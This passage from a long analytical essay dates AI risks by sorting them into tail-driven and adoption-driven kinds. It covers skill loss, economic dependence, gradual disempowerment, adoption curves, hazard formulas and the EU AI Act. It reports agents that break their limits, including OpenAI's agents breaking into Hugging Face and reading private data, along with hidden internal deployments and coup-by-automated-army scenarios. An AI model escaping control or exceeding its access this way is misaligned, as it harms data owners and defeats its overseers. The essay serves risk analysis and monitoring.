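Meng and Chen base this last assumption on research into forgetting and into pilots who rely on automation. It is plausible, but a more detailed version of their equation implies a milder ratchet. In that version, an investor's precision (the inverse of the error variance) falls by a fixed share each period and rises with practice. If a fully practised investor began giving AI half of the weight, their precision would fall by half and then level off.

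In that version, lost skill also returns with practice, but slowly. If precision fades by 2% a month, five years of complete reliance would leave about 30% of it, and regaining half of what was lost would take nearly three years. An economy could eventually reverse its dependence, but not quickly enough to help when a system suddenly stopped working.

In their data on US investment managers, the average similarity between two managers' portfolios rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in the period up to 2022, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. The growth of index investing or of a few giant technology companies could also explain this small increase. The data don't measure whether skills fade, and they end before AI agents became common.

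The ratchet makes people dependent on AI in general without necessarily tying them to one supplier. When the Pentagon replaced Claude with other models, its analysts did not have to go back to sorting every report by hand, so their old skills could keep fading even as the department became less dependent on Anthropic. A similar loss of skill across government and business could make it harder for people to regain influence they had handed to AI.

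### Dependence on AI investment

An economy can depend on building AI before it depends on using it. Furman estimated in November 2026 that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom. In an economy of a little over $30 trillion, that is roughly $100 billion or $200 billion a year. A few technology companies do most of the building, so their boards could cut much of this spending even if the typical firm uses little AI.

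Dependence on data-centre construction differs from dependence on agents, because existing data centres would keep running if construction stopped. Builders, equipment suppliers and shareholders would bear the immediate losses. These would be modest compared with normal US growth of around 2% a year, but if lenders lost money on unfinished projects, the losses from a sudden stop could exceed what the boom has added to the economy so far.

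Wider adoption could reduce this risk. Companies are building data centres because they expect many more customers to pay for AI later, so slow adoption by typical firms makes it more likely that construction will suddenly stop. Fear of that could also make a government reluctant to restrict an unsafe model, even while most businesses could still manage without it.

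## Gradual disempowerment through the replacement of human labour

In gradual disempowerment, people would lose the power to decide what AI is for as it took over their work, even if no AI system seized control. This goes further than economic dependence on AI, which may make AI expensive to give up but could still leave people in charge of its purpose. The risk depends mainly on wide adoption, because people keep much of their bargaining power as long as they are needed for important work. However, the number of firms using AI is a poor measure of how close the danger is, because a few highly automated companies could produce most of an economy's output, and a government could automate its army while the typical firm had hardly changed.

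### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people influence large institutions explicitly, when they vote or choose what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions cannot function without them. Governments need workers to pay taxes, officials to carry out policies and soldiers to obey orders. Publishers and film studios need people to create their work and to read or watch it.

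David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated their citizens well for the last 200 or 300 years because they needed them. On this view, states allowed freedom and private property largely because these were best for growth. That is probably part of the explanation, but plantation owners also needed their slaves' work, and being needed gives people leverage only if they can withhold their work or take it elsewhere.

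If AI does the work better and more cheaply, institutions lose this reason to serve people. This risk requires broad uptake, because the staff of a single automated firm can still find jobs with its competitors. Economists often reply that people will always have something worth selling, since even a less productive worker can trade profitably with a more productive one. Duvenaud accepts this in principle but thinks the trouble of employing people could outweigh what they produce, just as few businesses would want to hire 12-year-olds even for a dollar an hour.

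The change could begin with only a few adopters and spread to everyone else through competition. In the scenario described in 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, the first adopters don't feel that they are losing anything. A financial firm's AI outperforms human traders, or a politician wins an election with AI advice, and their rivals copy them. Later, a company's board may overrule its AI and see the share price collapse because the AI had the better strategy. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) theorises that future public institutions would behave similarly, because people deliberate slowly and officials would come to regard that slowness as an inefficiency to remove.

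Kulveit and colleagues also expect problems in the economy, the state and culture to worsen one another. Companies that earn most of the money can influence laws and the media, and the media can persuade voters that handing decisions to AI is sensible. So far, there has been a limit to how harmful a culture could become, because a society whose beliefs stopped people from working or raising children would decline. If machines did the work, a society could grow richer while its culture became steadily worse for the people in it. Changing a culture requires reaching many people, but a few popular chatbots could do that before most firms had automated anything.

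The loss becomes permanent only if people can no longer use any of the three to regain the others. That requires the broadest adoption of all, including by governments, and it might come late. Duvenaud expects the early years to look good for the average person, with cheaper goods and better services. He thinks the frightening phase would begin after the machine economy had doubled many times and was competing with people for land or energy.

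### Whether the typical firm has to adopt

The argument requires AI to replace most valuable human work, but this could happen without most firms adopting AI. Suppose an economy has 10,000 equally productive firms and 100 of them replace nearly all their staff. If those 100 grow by 50% a year while the others don't grow, they will produce more than all the others combined within 12 years. This could happen sooner if they take their rivals' customers. If 5,000 conventional firms then closed, the share of firms using AI would rise only from 1% to 2%, even though automated firms produced most of the output.

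Growth at that rate for so long would be extraordinary. The automated firms would need energy, land, licences and customers, and a government worried about unemployment could restrict any of these. But the argument does not depend on small businesses, such as corner shops, buying AI agents.

A state could also automate its army or administration on its own. Someone attempting a coup now has to persuade many commanders and soldiers to go along with it. Duvenaud points out that with an army of robots, controlling the few accounts that give them orders might be enough. Officials are a similar obstacle, because they can refuse an unlawful instruction, delay it or tell a journalist. A government that replaced them with obedient agents would remove that obstacle, even if private firms used no agents.

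Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is that people slowly lose their connection to the state until much of the military is automated, and then lose control quickly, perhaps in a coup. The quick loss of control could resemble one that starts in a single laboratory, except that people might be giving the orders.

### Firms, output, tax revenue and coercive power

Output measures this risk much better than the number of firms does, because it reflects how much of the economy still needs human work. But output does not measure how much a government depends on its citizens, which is partly a question of who funds the government.

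*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, compares the danger to that in countries that depend on oil. A government that earns most of its income from oil has less reason to look after its citizens, and the same might be true of one that mainly taxed AI companies. *Position* wrongly lists Saudi Arabia and Oman alongside Venezuela as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia may be a better warning because its citizens are fairly prosperous and still cannot vote out their government.

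Norway is the obvious counterexample. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) describes how Norway invests its oil income in a fund for long-term public benefit, and concludes that a capable state can turn concentrated profits into public wealth. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and its government still relies on people who work and pay taxes. Citizens whose work nobody needed might find it harder to win a fund like Norway's.

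A government can also come to depend less on its citizens while their incomes hold steady. Suppose a government collects $1,000 billion a year, with $800 billion from taxes on workers' pay and spending and $200 billion from AI companies. If a quarter of workers went on strike for a year, the government would lose $200 billion, or 20% of its revenue. Now suppose revenue from AI companies grows to $7,200 billion, while workers keep their jobs and earn as much as before. The same strike would cost the government only 2.5% of its revenue, so workers would have lost most of this leverage.

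Coercive power, meaning control of the army and police, matters most when people try to reverse the change. A government with a loyal automated army could ignore a strike, an election result or an owner's property rights. If people still staffed the army and police, they might refuse the government's orders, even if most other citizens had lost their wages. Coercive power is therefore the best single measure of when the loss could become permanent, while output and tax revenue are better for tracking its earlier stages.

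This means the risk does not depend purely on wide adoption. A single government could permanently disempower its own citizens by automating its forces. Disempowering humanity as a whole would require several powerful states to do this, or one to dominate the others.

### The legal rights of owners and voters

Tom Davidson, who has studied how AI could help a small group seize power, argues in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that people may keep control because they own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all the income they generate goes to people who own capital, who could have AI invest it well. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. Heads of state and company bosses would also keep their formal powers.

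Davidson therefore expects a small group to gain power rather than everyone to lose it. Davidson estimates that, if AI reliably does what its makers intend, everyone losing power is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that the ability to work is naturally spread across the population, while a few people own most of the capital and even fewer own AI services. Voters could demand a share of that wealth, and *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But their votes would still count only if the people in charge had some reason to respect them.

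Duvenaud replies that legal ownership is more fragile than it looks. The English aristocracy owned the land and had all the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who had held absolute power became figureheads. Similarly, a small group of people might nominally own a vast machine economy that they do not run or understand.

The comparison with kings is imperfect, because kings did not lose power quietly. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him executed. The people who displaced kings and aristocrats also wanted power for themselves, whereas an AI system that faithfully served its owner would not. Duvenaud concedes that people might keep collecting a small income forever. Davidson's objection is strong against the claim that all of humanity would lose its influence, but most of the danger to the majority remains.

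### Whether aligned AI would protect its users

Truthful AI systems that served their users well could warn people who were about to lose control and help them agree on a response. Davidson finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose power with such assistants advising them. Davidson also disputes that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself, because a competent and well-motivated system might serve people's interests better than they could themselves.

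Duvenaud calls such advice the biggest reason for hope but doubts it would be enough. People who make clickbait often know it wastes their viewers' time, and viewers often regret watching it. Giving every producer an obedient AI would not change what the market rewards. Governments might also forbid citizens to have AI that was fully on its user's side, since it could help citizens organise protests or a coup.

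An assistant can also serve its user at somebody else's expense. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) analyses this mathematically, using "empowerment" as a measure of how much a person can influence what happens next. An assistant that tries to raise its user's expected total empowerment over time, with later moments counting for less, will sometimes find an action that does so but lowers a bystander's total. This can happen at a bottleneck the assistant controls. For example, it might clear its user's path by pushing a box into the only doorway the bystander can use. The paper tests such cases in simple grid worlds, so it shows that the conflict is possible but not how often it would arise between real companies or citizens.

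In a discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a co-author of the original paper said the disagreement depends on whether problems of collective action become easier or harder as everybody gets smarter together. If several states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to it. They might also invent cleverer threats, or advise against any deal that could weaken their own side later. Nobody has yet observed such negotiations. Agreement seems more likely among a few governments than among thousands of competing firms, so good advice might prevent an arms race without stopping companies from replacing their staff.

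### Whether people would notice and respond

A gradual process should leave time to respond. Davidson argues that people will understand the problem much better once it has begun, and could use AI to help solve it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, considers the gradual scenarios unlikely to unfold as described, because they include feedback that makes the loss of control worse but none that slows it. In these scenarios, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička instead expects major conflict before the technology arrives, because people respond to what they believe is coming, just as even a financially sound bank can fail because its customers think it will.

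One reply is that the decline may be hard to see. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may lose control of military systems in steps so small that nobody notices until they have given up their authority. Another reply is that noticing may not help. Duvenaud's examples are the First World War, which many people could see coming, and companies that grow more bureaucratic each year even though everyone involved knows it.

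Members of parliament have noticed AI's effects on work, but so far they mostly want more AI. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, used language models to classify about 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. The share that dealt with AI and work rose but was still below 1% in 2026. Of the responses speakers proposed, 55.2% would support or invest in AI, 21.8% would regulate or restrict it, 20.6% would train workers and 2.3% would compensate people who lost out. The radical left most clearly favoured restriction. Radical-right parties supported adoption, although earlier research had found that workers at risk from automation were more likely to vote for them.

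The study partly supports both sides. Politicians began arguing about how far to restrain AI well before it had caused many job losses, as Jedlička would expect. But governing parties were more inclined than the opposition to promote AI, which fits the claim that competition pushes those in power to adopt it. The study also looked at speeches rather than laws, and parties had little reason to offer compensation while so few people had lost their jobs.

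### What businesses say about jobs

Between 17 November 2025 and 8 February 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026). According to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, 2.3% of businesses said that AI had raised employment, 2.0% that it had lowered it and 95.7% that it had made no difference. Weighting the answers by employment gives essentially the same result.

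These percentages probably describe businesses that use AI, not all businesses. When the Bureau asked the same question two years earlier, 5.4% reported a change, which is more than the roughly 5% of firms that used AI. Since 18% of firms used AI in the later survey, only about 0.4% of all firms would have cut jobs because of it.

The two surveys also suggest that employment effects did not become more common among firms using AI, since the share of those firms reporting any change fell from 5.4% to 4.3%. But the share of all firms reporting a change may have risen from about 0.3% to 0.8%, because many more firms were using AI. Part of that increase comes from the Bureau's broader definition of use.

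This is good evidence that AI had not caused widespread job losses at the firms using it by early 2026. About 117,000 businesses responded, only around 10% of those asked, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. But firms reported only the direction of the change in employment, not its size. If 23 firms each hire one person and 20 firms each dismiss ten, more firms report growth than decline, but total employment falls by 177.

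The question would also miss many jobs lost when a few highly automated firms outcompete conventional ones. A firm that closes no longer answers surveys, and one that shrinks because a rival has automated might truthfully say that its own use of AI had no effect.

The results are a weak guide to later years because most firms had barely reorganised. Tabarrok reports that 64% of adopters had changed nothing about their business to use AI, and only about a tenth said it had taken over a task from an employee. Within that tenth, however, the share in which AI had taken over "a large number" of tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also found that firms that used AI in more business functions, or invested more in it, were more likely to report job cuts. If this correlation is causal, job losses could grow as existing users integrate AI more deeply, even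 if no more firms adopt it.

Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to reduce employment slightly, while workers expected an increase, according to *Workers, bosses, disagree on whether AI will create jobs* (2026).

### Whether influence or jobs would go first

People could lose influence before many of them lost their jobs. Active-duty troops make up less than 1% of the US workforce, so replacing them all with AI would hardly change the employment figures but would remove one of the main limits on what a government can do. Employees could also keep their jobs while AI made the decisions. A minister might still sign every law, for example, after AI systems had proposed and drafted it and explained what the existing law meant.

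*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for an early form of gradual disempowerment in people's conversations with chatbots. It defines "situational disempowerment" as relying on AI in a way that leads people to a distorted view of reality, or to judgements or actions that do not reflect their own values. Following good advice doesn't count. The paper links this to the larger risk through competition. If teams of people and AI outperform people working alone but produce results that fit human values less well, important work could drift away from those values even while people are still employed to do it. Such a conversation requires only one user, so a single case is weak evidence of how close a society is to losing control.

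People could also keep their influence after losing their jobs. Laws, savings and the right to vote would not disappear as soon as wages did, and a country with mass unemployment but a human army and fair elections could still vote to share the profits of AI. Duvenaud expects unemployed citizens to become something like full-time activists, because lobbying for a larger income from the state would be their only way to get ahead. That could strengthen their influence for a while, but it would also give the government a reason to limit that influence.

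## What the cases share and what each risk implies for its date

Accidents, misuse and uncontrolled agents had all caused harm by July 2026, when only about a fifth of US businesses said they used AI. Correlated failure, economic dependence and gradual disempowerment have not yet happened on a large scale. The date of a tail-driven risk depends on how many permissive deployers there are and how likely each is to cause harm, while the date of an adoption-driven risk depends on how soon reliance on agents passes some threshold. The table covers these six risks and one mixed risk, an attack that spreads from agent to agent.

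| Risk | Who must act | What sets the first event | What sets the total harm | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | One deployer | How many agents can delete, publish or spend without confirmation | Number of users, accidents per user and cost of each | Yes, at PocketOS and in Summer Yue's inbox |
| Misuse | One attacker | Whether attackers can get a capable enough model | Number of exposed organisations and the quality of their defences | Yes, in the 2025 campaigns run with Claude Code |
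| Spreading attack | One attacker, plus many connected agents | When each compromised agent compromises more than one other | Number of agents within reach and speed of the response | No confirmed case outside a laboratory |
| Uncontrolled agent | One deployer, often an AI laboratory | Number of runs with wide access and little monitoring | What the agent reaches before somebody stops it | Yes, at Hugging Face |
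| Correlated failure | Many firms, or a few critical ones, that share a model | A fault in a model that does enough critical work | Share of critical work that stops and the time to recover | Not on a large scale with agents |
| Economic dependence | Many firms, or a few critical organisations | When replacing agents takes longer than the economy can bear | Value of the work that stops and how long it stops | Partly, at the US Department of Defense |
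| Gradual disempowerment | Many employers, or a state that automates its forces | When those in power no longer need people's work, taxes or obedience | Number of countries affected and whether people can reverse it | No |

Business adoption of AI was low at the time of each well-known case. About 10% of US businesses said they used AI to produce goods or services when Anthropic reported the first Claude Code campaign in August 2025. The Census survey later used a broader question. According to Kent Applied's copy of the Census series, the rate under that question was 17.5% when Koi Security revealed the malicious OpenClaw add-ons in early February 2026, and 21.5% when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

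Most of the deployers who caused accidents or lost control of agents, including Yue, PocketOS and OpenAI, had taken some precautions. A survey that asked deployers how careful they are would therefore miss many permissive ones. A better question would be what their agents can do without confirmation.

The table supports the sorting less strongly than it may seem to, because the harms that have already happened were fairly small, and large events tend to be rarer whatever their cause. No hobbyist's agent has caused a catastrophe either. A better test will come as adoption grows. If the sorting is right, large correlated failures should become more likely as critical work moves to agents, while new types of break-in should appear as new models and new forms of access arrive, even in years when business adoption hardly changes.

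### Counting chances for tail-driven risks

Let n be the number of permissive deployers and p the yearly chance that one of them causes a particular kind of event. The expected number of events per year, called the hazard, is

h = n × p

If the yearly hazard h stays constant, the average wait for the first event is 1/h years, and the chance of at least one event within t years is 1 − e^(−ht). Suppose 1,000 permissive deployers each have a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a disaster. The hazard is then 0.1 per year, so the average wait is ten years, and the chance of a disaster reaches 50% after about seven. Doubling the number of deployers halves both times.

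In practice, p rises as models become more capable and as deployers give them more access. If the hazard starts at h₀ and grows continuously at a yearly rate g, the chance of an event reaches 50% after

ln(1 + g × ln 2 / h₀) / g

years. For a hazard that starts at 0.1 and doubles every year, g is 0.69 and the wait is about 2.5 years instead of seven. Doubling the number of deployers now shortens it to 1.8 years. The wait no longer halves, because most of the danger lies in later years, and those were already close.

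Growth also makes an error in p less serious. If p is ten times lower than assumed, the 50% point moves from 7 years away to 69 when the hazard is constant, but only from 2.5 to 5.6 when it doubles every year. This helps because nobody knows n or p well. Counts of exposed OpenClaw instances differed about eightfold in one month. But the growth rate is also uncertain, and the date depends heavily on it.

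A year without an event does not rule out several in the next. If N deployers have gone a year without causing one, it is still plausible that p, each deployer's yearly chance of causing an event, is as high as about 3/N, because at that value there would be a 5% chance of a year with no events. For 10,000 deployers, that is 0.03%, which would mean an average of three events in the following year, and possibly more if the deployers switch to better models.

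Small accidents, break-ins and thefts have already happened, so the formula is now useful mainly for dating worse events. Each level of severity has its own n and p. Tens of thousands of hobbyists could lose their email to an agent, but far fewer deployers could black out a city by mistake. For a hidden deployment inside an AI company, n is just a handful of laboratories. Slower AI adoption by ordinary firms would therefore hardly change Cotra's estimate that agents will probably be able to set one up by about the end of February 2027.

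### Projecting a curve for adoption-driven risks

Many technologies spread slowly at first, then quickly, and then slowly again as few non-users remain. A logistic curve describes this pattern:

A = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here A is the share of firms using the technology at time t, K is the ceiling that A approaches, r is the slope and m is the date when A reaches half of K. If the ceiling is 100%, the logarithm of the odds, ln(A/(1 − A)), rises by r every year, so two observations are enough to fix the whole curve.

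The Census rate for all employer firms rose from 17.3% in the survey covering 3–16 November 2025 to 24.6% in the one covering 21 September to 4 October 2026. The log odds rose from −1.56 to −1.12 in 322 days, or about 0.50 a year. At that pace, adoption reaches 50% (log odds of 0) around the end of 2028 and 80% (log odds of 1.39) in autumn 2031. At half that pace, it reaches 80% in autumn 2036.

Both observations come from Kent Applied's copy, which matches the one national rate in the U.S. Census Bureau's May article, 19.8%. The Bureau reported that rate for surveys collected up to 3 May, and Kent Applied lists it for the two weeks to 19 April, the period those surveys asked about.

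The slope was about 0.32 up to early May and 0.71 afterwards. At the slower pace, adoption would reach 80% in summer 2034, and at the faster pace, in spring 2030. The ceiling is also a guess, since some businesses may never have a use for AI. If it is 60%, the same two observations imply that adoption reaches 50% around the end of 2029 and never reaches 80%. Two observations are too few to determine the ceiling, and even a long series reveals little about it until growth begins to slow.

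The choice of what to count matters just as much. The Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of US firms but employ 56.2% of workers. In a November 2025 Atlanta Fed survey of senior executives, 78% of the workforce worked at firms that used AI. By that measure, the economy had almost reached an 80% threshold six years before the date from the Census curve.

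The Census Bureau's own employment-weighted figure was only 32% at about the same time, so weighting explains just part of the difference. Allen suggests that another reason may be that businesses answering the Census survey report only substantial use.

Daily use by workers is probably a closer measure of dependence than either of the other measures. Allen cites a household survey in which 12% of the workforce used generative AI for work every day in November 2025, up from 9.1% a year earlier. On that trend, half of workers would use it daily by 2032, more than three years after half of firms would report using AI.

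| What the curve measures | Yearly slope | Reaches 50% | Reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 0.50 | End of 2028 | Autumn 2031 |
| Firms using AI, with half the slope | 0.25 | Early 2031 | Autumn 2036 |
| Firms using AI, with a ceiling of 60% | 0.61 | End of 2029 | Never |
| Firms using AI, weighted by employment (Census), with the same slope assumed | 0.50 | Mid-2027 | Early 2030 |
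| Workers using generative AI daily | 0.31 | Spring 2032 | Late 2036 |

The Census question covers any use of AI, however slight, so none of these dates is a forecast of economic dependence. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that, among firms using AI, 66% used it only to help people with tasks. If firms typically become unable to work without AI ten years after first using it, the 80% date for dependence is 2041. The actual delay is unknown and could matter more than anything in the table.

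Slower adoption would do much less to delay a tail-driven risk. If the permissive deployers are hobbyists and laboratories whose numbers do not depend on ordinary firms, halving the slope of the Census curve makes no difference. Even if they are a fixed share of the firms using AI, the delay is small because rising capability still increases the hazard. In the earlier example, where the hazard starts at 0.1 and doubles every year, the date by which the event is 50% likely to have happened would move from about 2.5 years away to about three, whereas the date for 80% adoption would move by five years.

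### Which risks slow diffusion can delay

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that AI will transform the economy and society over decades. They distinguish between inventing better methods, building products, adopting those products, and changing organisations, laws and habits to suit them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so the effects could be slow even if models improve quickly.

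They expect the slowest change where mistakes do the most harm. They had earlier examined about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as who might commit another crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old techniques, partly because complex models can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. The health software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its accuracy in testing partly depended on doctors recognising the illness first. Regulators, such as those who oversee medical devices, also slow adoption in these areas.

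Other firms may have to reorganise before they benefit much. After Edison opened his first central power station, electricity took nearly 40 years to show up clearly in productivity figures. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they had redesigned their buildings and their workers' jobs around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that although 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours.

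If 80% of US firms use AI by autumn 2031, that will be about nine years after the launch of ChatGPT, sooner than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor estimate in their essay. This would not refute them, because their estimate is for the changes that follow adoption, and most firms that used AI had changed nothing about their business to do so. The Census curve is therefore better evidence of how soon firms will start to use AI than of how soon it will transform them.

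The evidence on safety-critical uses is mixed. Health care is heavily regulated, yet 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, three percentage points above the national rate. In finance, the U.S. Census Bureau reported that 33.9% of businesses used AI in May, compared with 19.8% nationally. But a clinic might use AI only to write letters, so these rates do not show that AI is making medical decisions. The US military's use of Claude to sort intelligence reports during a war is better evidence that organisations sometimes move new models into high-stakes work within a few years.

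*Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, describes two possible replies from people who expect faster change. The first is that firms had to rearrange jobs around earlier technologies, while a sufficiently capable AI system might adapt itself to the job. The second is that start-ups, lightly regulated countries or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, could adopt AI early and outcompete cautious rivals. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, members of the AI Futures Project debate Narayanan and Kapoor and also reject the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly.

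The reply about early adopters matters most for dating risks because, if it is right, a few permissive firms could set the pace for everyone. If output moved to a few highly automated companies, an adoption curve based on the number of firms would date gradual disempowerment too late. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that safety concerns will still limit the pace through regulation, liability and customers' preferences. That may be true of companies that serve the public in well-regulated countries, but it is less certain for a government that automates its own army.

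Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that risks arise mainly at deployment rather than during development. This fits the cases of 2025 and 2026 if a laboratory's internal test counts as deployment. But a single deployment is enough to start a tail-driven risk, so slow adoption by everyone else does not delay it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that their arguments about the economy and about safety are largely separate, and that they do not rely on slow diffusion alone to keep AI safe. They argue that people can control AI systems through measures such as monitoring, fail-safes and limits on what a system may do, without first solving the problem of giving the systems the right goals. They also expect firms to adopt such controls because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good for business.

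That is plausible for ordinary firms, which lose money when their agents misbehave, but less convincing for the deployers behind tail-driven risks. A thief profits from the harm, a hobbyist may not understand the danger, and OpenAI and AISI had switched off some safeguards to measure what their models could do. Another critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, calls biosecurity the most concrete catastrophic risk. A small group that wanted to release a pathogen would not have to wait for hospitals or factories to reorganise.

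The slow spread of AI agents can therefore help in estimating when economic dependence, gradual disempowerment and large correlated failures might occur, and when total losses from everyday accidents might grow. It is almost no help in estimating when the first serious accident, intrusion or escape from control might happen.

### Capability and reach in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it identifies these models by both capability and reach. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The European Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert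 from a scientific panel.

An annex to the Act lists the criteria for these decisions. One is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market. The annex presumes such an impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Others include the number of end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

The two presumptions have different legal weight. A model above the computing threshold is presumed to belong in the systemic-risk category, while a model with 10,000 business users meets only one of the criteria for designation. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* says the Commission should base a designation on an overall assessment of all the criteria.

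Training compute is a rough proxy for p in the hazard formula, because a more capable model can do more harm in the hands of one deployer. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so over time a fixed threshold misses dangerous models. The European Commission may change the threshold or add others to keep up. Training compute also doesn't measure how many permissive deployers a model has or what they let it do. Autonomy and access to tools are closer to what makes an agent dangerous, and the AI Act Service Desk notes that they can be decisive in designating the models that agents run on.

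The reach criterion is better suited to adoption-driven risks, although it applies very early. Its threshold of 10,000 businesses is well under 0.1% of the tens of millions in the EU. A model could pass it years before the typical firm relied on that model, so the criterion is useful as an early warning of correlated failure. But it counts every business equally, so it would cover a model that 10,000 hairdressers used to send appointment reminders and miss one used by only 50 businesses, even if they handled most of Europe's payments.

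OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so the model had no business users, and a law based only on how widely a model is used would have missed it. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act may still apply to models that a company uses only internally. If so, the capability test could cover a laboratory's most dangerous models before any customer has access to them.

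The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as safety components in regulated products, until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the use. This order happens to suit the timing of the risks, since a dangerous model can cause harm before most firms use AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards.

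### Figures that would date each risk

The most useful figure for accidents would be the number of agents that can delete, publish or spend without confirmation, broken down by what they are connected to, but nobody publishes it. A rise among hobbyists would imply more lost files, whereas even a small rise among hospitals, banks or electricity companies would bring the first very damaging accident closer. Accidents per million hours of agent use would also help show whether agents were becoming more dangerous or just being used more.

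The date of a new type of misuse depends on when attackers can get a model capable of it. Researchers could record when a leading model first shows a dangerous ability in tests and how long downloadable models take to match it. If the usual delay is nine months, an ability that appears in a closed model in January will probably be available without any provider's controls by October. Attackers with stolen accounts could use it sooner. Once attacks have begun, the number of flaws attackers exploit is a better guide to harm than the number researchers publish.

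For uncontrolled agents, laboratories could publish how often agents break their limits per 100,000 runs and how long staff take to notice. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in nine days after the first of them had found a way to read private data there. Longer delays would be especially worrying, because a hidden deployment has to go unnoticed long enough to become useful to the agents. But a laboratory that detects no violations may have poor monitoring, which it could check by planting test violations and recording what share its monitors catch.

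For an attack that spreads between agents, marketplaces and social networks for agents could report the number of contacts per agent from their own records. The share of agents running the same software would give a rough upper limit on how many agents a single flaw could expose.

The date of a large correlated failure depends on how much critical work runs on the most widely used model. Regulators could ask banks, hospitals and electricity companies for this information. A logistic curve fitted to their answers would be much more informative than one fitted to the Census rate.

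The easiest way to measure economic dependence on agents is to switch them off temporarily. A firm could do this for a day and record which work stops and how long staff take to restore it. If firms repeated the test every year, the results would show whether dependence was growing, even if their use of AI stayed the same. The Census Bureau could collect estimates more cheaply. Its supplementary survey already asks about AI in 15 business functions, and it could also ask how long each function would take to resume without AI.

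The main figures for gradual disempowerment are the share of output that requires human work, the share of tax revenue that comes from workers, and the share of military and police work that AI can do without human cooperation. Surveys of job losses are less useful, but they may give early signs in particular industries. Tabarrok notes that in every sector except information, at least 92% of firms reported no effect on employment.

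### When a risk needs both a trigger and exposure

A mixed risk has one date for its first event and another for when its losses become serious. Its expected yearly loss is

n × p × E × L

where n × p is the expected number of events, E is the number of firms exposed to each event and L is the average loss per exposed firm.

Suppose a type of attack affects every firm that uses AI, and exposure follows the Census curve. In autumn 2031, 80% of firms would be exposed, or 53% if the curve were half as steep. Slower adoption would therefore cut that year's losses by a third without delaying the first attack. If the number of attacks doubled every year, it would be about 30 times as high as in autumn 2026 at either rate of adoption, so a reduction of a third would be hard to notice. Slower adoption could increase losses if it left firms without AI tools for finding and fixing their own weaknesses.

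Other mixed risks cannot begin until exposure passes a threshold. For an attack that spreads between agents, the expected date of the first large outbreak is the date exposure passes the threshold plus the average wait for an attack. If agents became sufficiently connected at the start of 2029 and somebody launched such an attack about twice a year, the first large outbreak would come around the middle of 2029. Attacks launched before 2029 would have failed to spread, which could leave people with a false sense of security.

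One type of risk can also trigger another. An uncontrolled agent that damaged a model provider's systems could stop work at every firm that relied on that provider, so a single laboratory's mistake would cause a correlated failure. The chance of this happening next year depends on how that laboratory runs its agents. The severity depends on how much critical work other organisations have moved to the provider by then, and could range from a few websites closing for an afternoon to a country's payments halting.
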